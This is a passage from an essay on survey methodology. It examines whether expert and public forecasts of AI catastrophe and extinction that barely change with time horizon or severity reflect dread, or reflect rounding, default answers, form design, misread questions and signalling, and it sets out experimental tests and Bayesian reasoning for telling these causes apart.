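None of these estimates is flat. A constant hazard rate from mid-2022 would give a horizon ratio of about 0.11 between 2030 and 2100, and both groups' ratios were far lower. The AI experts' figures for catastrophe imply an annual risk of about 0.04% until 2030, 0.24% from then until 2050, and 0.15% for the rest of the century. The experts apparently expected the danger to arrive with systems that did not yet exist and then to decline somewhat.

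The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk rises with time in both groups. The AI experts thought extinction about a seventeenth as likely as catastrophe by 2030 and a quarter as likely by 2100. This makes sense if killing everyone takes a more capable AI, or more time, than killing a tenth of humanity.

The ratios are less precise than they look. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' estimate of extinction by 2100. Even if the experts' 12% estimate for catastrophe were exact, the severity ratio could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.83. The superforecasters' interval for extinction is narrower, at 0.1% to 0.75%.

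The design also made flat answers less likely, because forecasters saw the dates and severities side by side, had months to think about them, and had teammates who could challenge an odd pattern.

### The 2026 expert panel

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Besides the forecasts of AI catastrophe quoted near the start, the panel gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

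| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 2030 divided by 2100 | 2050 divided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The rapid scenario matters most for the test because the experts were asked to assume that powerful AI arrives by 2030. If they thought the outcome would follow quickly, their probabilities for 2050 and 2100 should have been nearly the same. Instead, their probability for 2100 was twice that for 2050. Their forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% afterwards, so they expect the danger to last for decades after the AI appears.

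This shows that expecting a quick outcome is unusual among the experts on this panel. The expectation could still be right, but a respondent who uses it to justify flat answers should be ready to argue for it.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Every AI catastrophe would also meet this threshold, so we can compare the experts' 62% with their 2% for catastrophe by 2050. The ratio is about 0.03, so the experts aren't using one number for everything that could go wrong with AI.

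They also estimated that, if the smaller disaster happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

The panel gave no new estimate of extinction risk alongside these figures, so the severity ratio between catastrophe and extinction still comes from the 2022 tournament. But for each respondent, the institute did divide the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by the estimated risk of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median of these individual ratios was 67%, the same as the ratio of the two medians, 10% and 15%. If the institute published individual horizon ratios in the same way, readers could see how many experts gave flat answers.

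### A five-step scale of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international AI experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may change their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided their probability for the next five years among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

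"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute used a far higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the lower threshold if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and self-replication.

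Because the five levels exclude one another, nobody could give an incoherent answer. When the probabilities are added up from the top, an outcome that is "severe" or worse is always at least as likely as a "catastrophic" one. An expert could still give a flat answer by assigning all the probability of non-negligible outcomes to the top level, but the panel put considerable probability on the middle levels, "substantial" and "severe", as well as on "catastrophic".

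The experts' estimates also changed with the scenario. With pragmatic safety measures in place, only five risks kept a chance of catastrophe above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. It is suspicious that none fell lower, because the risks range from weapons to threats that the experts considered much less serious. People who have five boxes to fill may put a few per cent in each, whatever the risk.

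The problem is clearer when the 24 risks are combined. If they all led to the same disasters, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 21.5%. If they were independent, it would be about 89%, even using the lowest figures the published thresholds allow. The true chance must lie between the two. The institute's panel gave only about a 16% chance, by 2031, to an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower death threshold.

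Several differences could explain this. The Delphi figures are averages, which a few high answers can raise, while the panel's are medians. The Delphi definition also covers intangible harms. Subadditivity probably also contributed, since the experts judged the 24 risks separately. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

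Their study used a single five-year horizon, so it can't show whether the experts would have answered differently for a longer period. Differences between groups are also easy to overlook. Their introduction gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as roughly 3%, which was the AI experts' median, while the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

### What the public has answered

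Most polls of the public ask people to choose from labels such as "somewhat likely" and report the share who chose each. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 9% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought it was at least moderately likely to do so within 50 years.

More people were concerned about the longer period, so the group did not ignore the time horizon. But dividing 9 by 22 doesn't give a horizon ratio, because these are shares of people, not estimates of probability. Suppose everyone calls an event "moderately likely" once its probability reaches 20%. If everyone's estimate rose from 19% to 21%, the share would jump from 0% to 100%. If everyone's estimate rose from 2% to 18%, the share would not change. A poll like this can show that answers moved and in which direction, but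 not whether they moved enough.

The same limit applies to a more recent poll that covered two levels of severity. YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. At least 10% of respondents must therefore have considered a loss of control likely but not the destruction of humanity. The share who considered both likely could be anywhere from 16% to 53%.

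We can't tell how many of those people gave the two outcomes the same probability. The events also aren't strictly nested, since people could use an AI they fully control to destroy humanity. Pollsters don't appear to have asked the public in 2025 or 2026 for probabilities of human extinction from AI over two different periods.

An older study did ask for probabilities, but of extinction from any cause. The 395 people who took part online in 2018 gave median estimates of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. At a constant hazard rate, 1% over 50 years would become 2% over 100 years and about 10% over 500. The estimates rose faster than that between 50 and 100 years. Between 100 and 500 years they rose slightly more slowly than a constant rate implies, since 5% per century would give 23%.

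The middle figure agrees with more recent work by Coleman and colleagues, in which two samples of Americans also gave a median of 5% for this century. The 2018 answers rose with the time horizon, at least for the group, which suggests that dread of extinction alone does not make people ignore time. But people might also choose round numbers like 1%, 5% and 20% if they knew only that a longer period should get a higher number.

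### Where flat answers appear

The comparisons that allow a ratio between probabilities of AI disasters fall into two sets.

| Group | Comparison | Did each person see both questions? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment: within 100 years and ever | No | 0.89 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome: through loss of control and through any AI advance | No | 1.20 |
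| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe: by 2030 and by 2100 | Yes | 0.03 |
| AI experts, 2022 | By 2100: extinction and catastrophe | Yes | 0.25 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe: by 2030 and by 2100 | Yes | 0.005 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100: extinction and catastrophe | Yes | 0.18 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Catastrophe: by 2030 and by 2100 | Yes | 0.06 |

Flat or reversed answers come only from AI researchers who each saw a single question in a long survey, while clearly different answers come from forecasters and experts who saw the questions together. Because the two groups differ both in who they are and in how they were questioned, these results don't establish that forecasters reason more carefully than researchers. The researchers might have separated the outcomes if they had seen all three wordings, and the experts' answers for different dates might have been closer together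 if each expert had seen only one date.

Mellers's experiment on the fall of Assad showed that who answers can matter even when each person sees only one period. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment on AI, in which superforecasters and AI researchers would each be randomly assigned a short or a long period.

The researchers' comparison also covered two periods for which nearly equal answers are reasonable. Of the two results in the table that look bad for the researchers, only the 1.20 is clearly an error. That error concerns the cause of the disaster, with severity and horizon held constant.

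The people whose estimates attract the most criticism are largely missing from these surveys. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a probability for only one outcome and one date. The nearest evidence comes from the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Their severity and horizon ratios were both high, but they answered after eight weeks of reading and debate.

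## Ruling out causes of flat answers other than feeling

Dread may have influenced the flat and reversed answers in the AI surveys. But people can also give flat answers because of the form they fill in, because they round, or because they miss a word in the question, and none of these causes requires any feeling about AI. A critic who blames dread has to rule them out. Each has effects a researcher can check for, often by adding a question or running a second version of the survey.

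### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. People then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were now 1 in 30 million for AI, a 600,000-fold drop, and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

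This experiment makes it hard to take the level of any percentage from the public at face value. The effect on flatness is less clear, because both questions ended in 2100. The only ratio we can calculate is between the estimates for extinction through AI and extinction from any cause. It was 0.4 with percentages and 0.5 with odds, so it changed little even though both estimates fell sharply. If the ratio between time horizons is similarly stable, a person's estimates could be wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands and still respond sensibly to time.

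The follow-up changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell which lowered the estimates. Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One thought odds remind people of lotteries and percentages remind them of elections. Another suspected the examples, and proposed showing one group the same rare events as percentages and another group more common events as odds. One such event was dying in a car accident, with a lifetime risk of 1 in 100.

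The organisers did not try the odds version on their experts or superforecasters. An institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less than the public, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers "at some scale", but doubt it would be drastic, because the researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Both guesses are reasonable, but nobody has tested them in these groups.

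Odds can also distort the ratios if readers mistake a larger denominator for a larger risk, an error that *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns about. A respondent who thinks the risk is higher over a century than over ten years might enter 1 in 1,000 for ten years and 1 in 10,000 for the century. Her horizon ratio would be 10, and a researcher could take her error as a sign of muddled or emotional thinking.

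### How much rounding can hide

A researcher can calculate how large a difference rounding could hide. If a person rounds to the nearest ten, an answer of 10% stands for anything between 5% and 15%, so two answers of 10% could hide a horizon ratio as low as a third. With rounding to the nearest five, the ratio could be as low as 0.6. Neither kind of rounding can turn 1% and 10% into the same answer.

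Rounding can hide even large proportional differences between estimates near zero. In the 2018 online survey of 395 people, 34% typed 0 for extinction within 50 years and 19% typed 1, while only 5% typed a number in between. For 100 years, 20% typed 0 and 12% typed 1. Many of these people may have believed the risk was larger over the longer period but rounded both answers to the same number.

Inviting people to use decimals may not be enough. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018), about 1,800 Dutch adults typed their answers to a series of probability questions, and only two used a decimal on the first question, which was about the next day's weather. A better method is to show anyone who answers between 0% and 1% a second scale that enlarges that range. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite a 2011 study in which this reduced the number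 of zeros and made the answers better predictors of people's attitudes and behaviour. An older version enlarged the bottom of the scale for everybody. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale for Assessing Risk* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) tested whether that version pushed estimates down, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite it as a criticism.

Rounding can also make the averages of small groups equal by chance. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people tend to give probabilities in multiples of 5 or 10 percentage points. The average of a few such answers can only take certain values, so a narrow event and a wider one are more likely to get exactly the same average. A pilot survey with ten people per question could look flat for this reason alone.

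Comparing people by how worried they are can help show whether rounding or dread causes flat answers. People who think the risk is tiny have the most trouble expressing it in whole percentages, and they are mostly the least worried. Flat answers should therefore be more common among calm people if rounding is the cause, and among frightened people if dread is.

### Saying 50% to mean "I don't know"

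In the 1990s several surveys asked people how likely they were to die of causes such as breast cancer, and surprisingly many answered 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies and found that this excess vanished when people chose from a scale with explicit options. They concluded that some people who have to come up with a number themselves use "fifty-fifty" to say they have no idea.

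Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested the explanation on a much larger sample of 5,366 people. They randomly assigned people to type a number, to click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or to click on the line and then adjust the answer under a magnifier. The 18 questions covered dying within ten years, catching the flu and other health matters. Answers of 0%, 50% and 100% made up 31% of the typed answers and 5% of those on the plain line. Part of this drop occurred because a click records two decimals and rarely lands on exactly 50.00. After rounding to whole numbers, the shares were 32% for typed answers, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier. The lines helped people with weak number skills the most. Answers on the lines were related to people's health and behaviour at least as closely as typed answers were, so the extra precision was not just noise.

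On a clickable line, a person who means to give the same answer twice will usually miss by a fraction of a point. These small misses sharply lower the share of identical answers even if the ratio between each person's answers stays close to 1, so researchers who test for flat answers on such a scale should rely on the ratios.

The line may also change how people express ignorance without reducing it. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) compared typed answers with answers on an explicit scale. Its results suggested that people who would have typed 50% to mean "no idea" spread out over the whole scale. Their average would stay near 50% whatever the question, which can flatten a group's average even when such people are a small minority. Suppose 90% of a group give 1% for ten years and 10% for a century, and the other 10% answer 50% both times. The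 averages are 5.9% and 14%, a ratio of 0.42 instead of 0.10. The medians are still 1% and 10%.

Throwing out every answer of 50% would be a mistake, since some people mean it. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) estimates how many don't. Americans surveyed between 1999 and 2001 imagined investing $1,000 in the stock market and gave the lowest and highest value it might have a year later, then the chance that it would exceed various amounts. Someone who says the lowest possible value is $600, and then gives a 50% chance that it will exceed $500, can't have meant both answers. Gouret concluded that at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. But the 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, and most of the rest were other round numbers, such as 10% or 20%.

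Some surveys ask people who answer 50% whether they mean even chances or are unsure. For AI risk, it would be better to ask everyone, because someone who is unsure could as easily answer 10%. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked this of people who had just estimated their chance of dying within ten years. Those who had said 50% were more likely than others to explain that they had no idea or that nobody can know.

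Ignorance alone doesn't explain the answers to the 2018 survey about extinction. The share of people who gave extinction at least a 50% chance rose from 6% for the next 50 years to 13% for 100 years and 30% for 500. If these answers only meant "I don't know", and people knew equally little about each period, the share would have stayed the same. However, respondents were less confident about the longer periods, so ignorance may account for part of the rise.

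### Drifting towards a middle value

People who doubt that their answer is right may give a number between their own estimate and some middle value. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) calls this doubt cognitive uncertainty and uses the tendency to explain errors in choices about risk, in forming beliefs and in economic forecasts. The more doubt people had, whether on their own or because the experimenters made the problem complicated, the less their answers responded to the true probabilities.

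In the model behind this, as Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) summarise it, a person begins with a default answer and then deliberates imperfectly, and the harder she finds the deliberation, the more weight she leaves on the default. In experiments for a working paper, Enke and Graeber also changed the default to check that answers moved with it. Their column on the research, *Cognitive uncertainty*, gives the example of Barack Obama in 2011. Intelligence officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at anything from 30% to 95%, and Obama replied, "This is 50:50."

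For a survey about AI, we can write the drift as a weighted average, where λ is the weight on the default:

stated answer = (1 − λ) × considered estimate + λ × default

Suppose a respondent who thought carefully would estimate the risk at 1% over ten years and 10% over a century. The table shows the answers she would give with two different defaults.

| Weight on the default (λ) | Default 50%: ten years, century | Horizon ratio | Default 10%: ten years, century | Horizon ratio |
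|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1%, 10% | 0.10 | 1%, 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 10.8%, 18% | 0.60 | 2.8%, 10% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 25.5%, 30% | 0.85 | 5.5%, 10% | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 40.2%, 42% | 0.96 | 8.2%, 10% | 0.82 |

If respondents give a default answer of 50% a weight of only one fifth, their answers look six times flatter. The affect heuristic could cause the same flattening, but a default can cause it even in respondents who are not frightened.

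A default of 50% can't explain the answers of people who give small numbers, though. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction by 2030 was 0.02%. If the typical expert had put a weight of one thousandth on 50%, that would have added 0.05%, which is more than the whole estimate. Someone who answers 10% to everything would need a default of about 10%, which they could have picked up from the public debate, where that figure comes up often.

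Researchers could test whether unsure respondents fall back on a default number by showing them published figures before they answer. Half could read that superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and half that AI researchers' median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%. If unsure respondents move towards whichever figure they read, and by about the same amount for ten years as for a century, they are relying on a default. Some may reasonably treat the figure as evidence, so researchers should check how much the ratio between the ten-year and century estimates changes, as well as the level.

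Judgments about time may be especially prone to this effect. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, by Enke and Graeber, people chose between rewards at different dates, and those who were unsure of their choices treated different delays as somewhat alike. A respondent who finds it hard to think about 2126 might do the same with deadlines, although choosing a reward is a different task from forecasting.

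Enke and Graeber, with Ryan Oprea and Jeffrey Yang, extended the idea in *Behavioral Attenuation* (2024), running more than 30 experiments on topics from saving and taxes to forecasting. In over 90% of them, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to the facts that should have mattered. This also weakens some of the evidence for the affect heuristic. People who would pay $80 to save either 2,000 or 200,000 birds may have had no idea what a bird is worth. The students in Basel may have been more sure how to weigh a loss of money than a week of insomnia.

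Researchers can separate doubt from dread by asking respondents how sure they are of each answer and how much dread they feel. If doubt flattens the answers, unsure respondents should give flatter answers whether or not they are frightened, and people who find bananas as hard to judge as AI risk should give equally flat answers about bananas.

### The number of boxes on the form

People asked to divide 100% among several outcomes may start from an equal share for each and then adjust too little. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggest this explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They found that people's probabilities leaned towards an even split over whatever categories the form listed. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among leading experts in decision analysis.

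The same respondent can therefore look flat or sensitive depending on the form. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 1% in each of the next ten decades, 10% in all, and gives a weight of 0.3 to an equal split across the boxes. If the form has three boxes (within ten years, later in the century, not this century), she will answer about 10.7%, 16.3% and 73%, and her horizon ratio will be 0.40. If the form has a box for each decade and one for "not this century", she will give each decade about 3.4%, and her ratio will be 0.10, which matches her beliefs. But her total for the century will rise from 27% to 34%.

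This may also help explain why AI researchers in 2023 gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average of 9% when these were one of five boxes, but gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2% in a question of its own. An equal share is 20% with five boxes and 50% with two (it happens or it doesn't). Answers that put a weight of 0.24 on the equal share and 0.76 on an underlying estimate of 5.5% would produce these averages. But two unknowns can fit almost any two numbers, so the calculation proves little. Applied to the 2022 averages, it gives a weight of 0.06 and an underlying estimate of nearly 14%. AI researchers are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the number of boxes is probably only part of the explanation.

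### Misreading the question

A person who overlooks the date will give the same answer for ten years as for a century. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the words "within the next 100 years" came at the end of a long question. The published table prints them in bold, but Grace and colleagues note that the original question did not. If a quarter of respondents missed the phrase, the observed 1.8-point gap between the century wording and the general wording would correspond to a 2.4-point gap among those who read it.

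Experts sometimes misread questions. The same survey asked researchers to imagine that the field had received only half as much funding, computing power or other input over the past decade, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings because far more people answered 0% or 100% than they had expected. They also think some participants may have answered the question about automating every occupation as if it were about adoption, although it was only about feasibility.

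To test whether respondents overlooked the end date, a researcher can print it in bold and have them type it before they give a probability. If flat answers then disappear, overlooking the date is a likely cause. Judging by feeling is still possible, because people who do so also become more sensitive to size when something draws their attention to it. Flat answers that persist are more informative, because those respondents knew the date and ignored it anyway. Afterwards, the researcher can ask which year each question named and check whether people who remember correctly gave flatter answers than people who don't.

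Differences in severity can similarly disappear when a question combines extinction with another outcome. Suppose a respondent gives 1% to extinction from AI and 9% to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. She will correctly answer 10% when asked about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If another survey asks her about an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, she might say 10% again. A reader who shortens the combined question to "extinction" will calculate a severity ratio of 1, although the respondent gave extinction only 1%.

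Replacing a word with a synonym seems to matter less. The 2018 survey asked some people how likely humans were to "go extinct" and others how likely they were to "be wiped out", and the answers did not differ significantly. A researcher can check whether people are merging different outcomes by asking separately about everyone dying, about survival under permanent loss of control, and about a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. People who had merged these outcomes will give different numbers, while people who consult one feeling about AI may give nearly the same number for all three.

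### Careless answers and consistent ones

Someone who wants to finish a survey quickly may type the same number in every field or type numbers at random. Both habits flatten a group's results. Random numbers between 0 and 100 average about 50 for every question, so they affect the averages in the same way as answers of 50% that mean "I don't know".

Even volunteers who care about the subject get tired. In comments under the institute's announcement, participants in the 2022 tournament said the work took far longer than they had expected. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and lost motivation. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

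A researcher can catch careless answers with a question that has a known solution. The chance of rolling at least one six is about 17% with one roll of a die and 84% with ten. People who give the same number for both were not paying attention or did not understand the question, so researchers can't learn anything about dread from their flat answers about AI.

The wish to look consistent affects only people who answer more than one question. Suppose people asked first about the next ten years give an average of 4%, then 5% for the century, while people asked first about the century give 12%, then 10% for ten years. Nearly everyone gives similar answers to both questions, but the ratio of the two groups' first answers, 4% to 12%, is 0.33. If feeling caused the flat answers, the two groups' first answers would be similar too.

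A wish to appear consistent can't explain the flat answers in the 2023 survey, since each researcher saw only one wording. It may matter more for public figures. Someone who once gave a journalist an estimate of 10% may repeat it for years, even when asked about a different outcome or time horizon, to avoid seeming to have changed her mind.

### Guarding against the costlier mistake

Underestimating the probability of a disaster is often a worse mistake than overestimating it, so people may raise their estimates to allow for this. In *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009), by Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn, participants could see the true probability in an unambiguous display, yet they judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were more neutral. Harris, Corner and Hahn attribute the higher estimates to the greater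 harm from underestimating, and argue that severity does not in itself bias judgments of probability.

If a person considers each point of underestimation k times as bad as each point of overestimation, her best answer is the number she thinks has a k/(k + 1) chance of being too high. Suppose she thinks a full analysis would put the risk of extinction anywhere between 0% and 10%, and the risk of catastrophe anywhere between 0% and 20%, with every value in each range equally likely. If she considers both mistakes equally bad, she will say 5% for extinction and 10% for catastrophe, a severity ratio of 0.5. If she considers underestimation nine times as bad for extinction but still weighs the two mistakes equally for catastrophe, she will say 9% and 10%, a ratio of 0.9.

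Her answers are nearly flat because she guards more against missing the worse disaster. If she had guarded equally against missing either one, she would have said 9% and 18%, and the ratio would have stayed at 0.5. The horizon ratio should change little unless she considers a warning about the next ten years more urgent than one about the century.

A respondent might calmly raise her estimate for a worse disaster, as an engineer adds a safety margin to a bridge. Fear would also raise it, but a researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing disasters that people can and cannot prevent. For example, respondents could estimate the risk from an asteroid that spacecraft could deflect and from an equally deadly one that they could not. A safety margin makes sense only for the first, because a warning about the second would be useless, whereas fear should raise both estimates. It also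 helps to tell respondents that nobody will act on their answers and that the researcher wants their best guess, with no margin.

### Giving one number to every question

Some people choose a number for its effect on listeners. Hinton used 10% to convey that something extremely serious could happen. Someone with that aim has no reason to change the number when the question changes from ten years to a century. They may have a careful forecast that they aren't reporting.

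The control items can't separate signalling from fear. Because signalling depends on who will see the answers, the researcher can randomly tell respondents either that their answers will appear under their names or that they will remain anonymous. Fear should affect both groups about equally, so if the ratios are much closer to 1 in the named group, some respondents were signalling.

Another method is to reward people for predicting what others will say. A respondent who answers 10% to every question may still expect other people to give a lower estimate for ten years than for a century. That would show she understands the difference but chose to leave it out of her own answers.

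The institute's 2022 tournament paid for such predictions, and the forecasters who were best at them gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is not evidence that the others were signalling, because most participants were superforecasters, who gave low estimates, and people who share a group's typical view may find it easier to guess. The tournament also paid for persuasive arguments, which could have encouraged some participants to argue for a number as well as forecast one.

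### Telling the explanations apart

Several causes can affect the same person's answers, so a researcher should measure how much each one contributes. She can randomly assign respondents to four versions of the survey: the ordinary one, one with a better scale, one with a reminder of the date, and one with both changes. The better scale is a line from 0% to 100%, followed by an enlarged line for answers below 1%. For the reminder, people type the end date before they answer. Suppose people's own beliefs about powerful AI imply a horizon ratio of 0.3, and the median ratio is 0.9 in the ordinary version, 0.6 with the better scale, and 0.35 with both changes. Feeling can then explain very little of the flatness. If the ratio instead stays at 0.85 with both changes, neither the scale nor an overlooked date can be the main cause.

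The link between flat answers and worry needs the most care. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. They may be anxious in general, but they may also have a higher default or a considered view that civilisation is fragile. Comparing each person's answers about AI with their own answers about bananas is therefore safer than comparing worried people with calm ones.

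The table gives the signs to expect from each explanation. The last column assumes that the reminder works only by making people notice the date.

| Explanation | Control items also flat? | Flatter among the worried? | Gone with a better scale? | Gone after a reminder of the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling replaces the forecast | No, if they evoke little feeling | Yes | No | Partly, if the date becomes easier to weigh |
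| Scale or rounding hides small probabilities | Yes, if equally unlikely | No, more common among the calm | Yes | No |
| "Fifty-fifty" means "I don't know" | Yes, if equally unfamiliar | No | The 50s go, but the average may stay flat | No |
| Drift towards a middle value | Yes, if equally hard to judge | Only if the worried are also less sure | Partly, if the default moves | Partly |
| Equal shares for every box | Yes | No | Changes with the number of boxes | No |
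| Overlooking the date | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Merging extinction with other outcomes | No | Not necessarily | No | No, but gone when the outcomes are separate |
| Carelessness | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Wish to look consistent | Yes | No | No | No, but absent from first answers |
| Guarding against the costlier mistake | Only for severe events that people can prevent | Possibly | No | No |
| One number as a signal | No | Probably | No | No, but weaker when answers are anonymous |

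## Deciding how much flat answers count as evidence of affect

Affect is one of several possible causes of flat answers, so a researcher who finds them can only say how probable it is that affect produced them. Doctors have the same problem with a test that sometimes comes back positive for healthy people.

### Flat answers as a medical test

Flat answers can be treated as a positive result on a diagnostic test for reliance on affect. The test gives a false positive when a respondent answers 10% to two questions because she rounds, and a false negative when a respondent relies on dread but adds a few points for the century-long horizon because it sounds long.

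Nobody has measured how common these errors are, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents relied on affect, a prior probability of 40%. Suppose also that respondents who relied on affect have a 70% chance of giving flat answers, and the others have a 50% chance, from all other causes combined. Then 280 of the 400 give flat answers, and so do 300 of the other 600. Of these 580 people, 280 relied on affect, so flat answers raise the probability of affect from 40% to 48%.

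The same calculation is shorter with odds and the likelihood ratio, which is 70% divided by 50%, or 1.4:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 1.4 ≈ 0.93

Odds of 0.93 are a probability of 48%, so a flat answer raises the researcher's estimate that a person relied on affect from 40% to 48%. More than half of the people who gave flat answers did not rely on affect. Answers that vary are similarly weak evidence. Of the 420 people who gave them, 120 (29%) relied on affect.

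Control items improve the test. Suppose the researcher counts a result as positive only if the answers about AI are flat and the answers about banana plantations are not. A positive result has a 50% chance under affect and a 10% chance under the other causes, a likelihood ratio of 5. She finds 200 true positives and 60 false ones, so the probability of affect rises to 77%. She also misses 200 people who relied on affect, up from 120, because some of them gave flat answers about banana plantations too. She should not multiply 5 by the earlier ratio of 1.4, since that would count the flat AI answers twice.

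Much depends on the starting figure:

| Probability of affect before the test | After flat answers on AI (ratio 1.4) | After flat answers on AI only (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 36% |
| 40% | 48% | 77% |
| 70% | 77% | 92% |

The same flat answers will seem like confirmation to someone who already suspected that fear drives most estimates, but they won't convince a doubter. Both will have reasoned correctly, because they started with different beliefs.

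### Why the test works worst on the people critics have in mind

The 50% and the 10% are averages over everyone who did not rely on affect, so they depend on who those people are. This invented mixture produces both figures:

| How the respondent reached her answers | Share of those who did not rely on affect | Chance of flat answers on AI | Chance of flat answers on AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, and expects powerful AI within ten years | 5% | 90% | 80% |
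| Rounds, uses a default or overlooks the date | 60% | 70% | 7% |
| Forecasts, and expects powerful AI later | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Questions about bananas help identify people who round, because rounding flattens all their answers, but not forecasters who expect powerful AI soon, because that belief flattens only their answers about AI. Such forecasters may be rare in a sample of the public, but they are probably common among AI safety leaders, whose median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. If the three shares were 60%, 25% and 15%, a respondent who did not rely on affect would have about a 50% chance of giving flat answers on AI only. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1, and a 40% prior would stay at 40%.

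The control items make the test informative about the public, but they may add nothing when the respondent is a researcher at an AI company. The useful comparisons for her are with her own timeline and her answer to the twelve-month question.

### What flat answers establish

Suppose a respondent's beliefs about timing imply a horizon ratio of 0.3, and she answers 10% for both ten years and a century. Her answers conflict with those beliefs, but the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the century figure is right, the ten-year figure should be 3%, and if the ten-year figure is right, the century figure should be about 33%. Her beliefs about timing could also be wrong, or all three could be. A critic who concludes that her estimates are too high is therefore making an additional assumption. The researcher can ask which figure she had thought about before the survey, but her reply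 would show only which one she is more attached to.

Answers that vary properly with the horizon don't rule out affect either. Fear that triples the odds at every horizon leaves the ratio between estimates for different horizons almost unchanged. The test would also miss some other influences on the level of the estimates, such as selection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a belief that AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers, and that colleagues then reinforce it. Such a group's estimates could be too high and still vary correctly with the horizon.

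### Groups and individuals

A conclusion about a group doesn't easily apply to its individual members. Suppose 60% of those who read the frightening account give flat answers, against 45% of those who read the calm one. Because a computer assigned the accounts at random, the frightening account must have flattened the answers of at least 15% of its readers, leaving chance aside.

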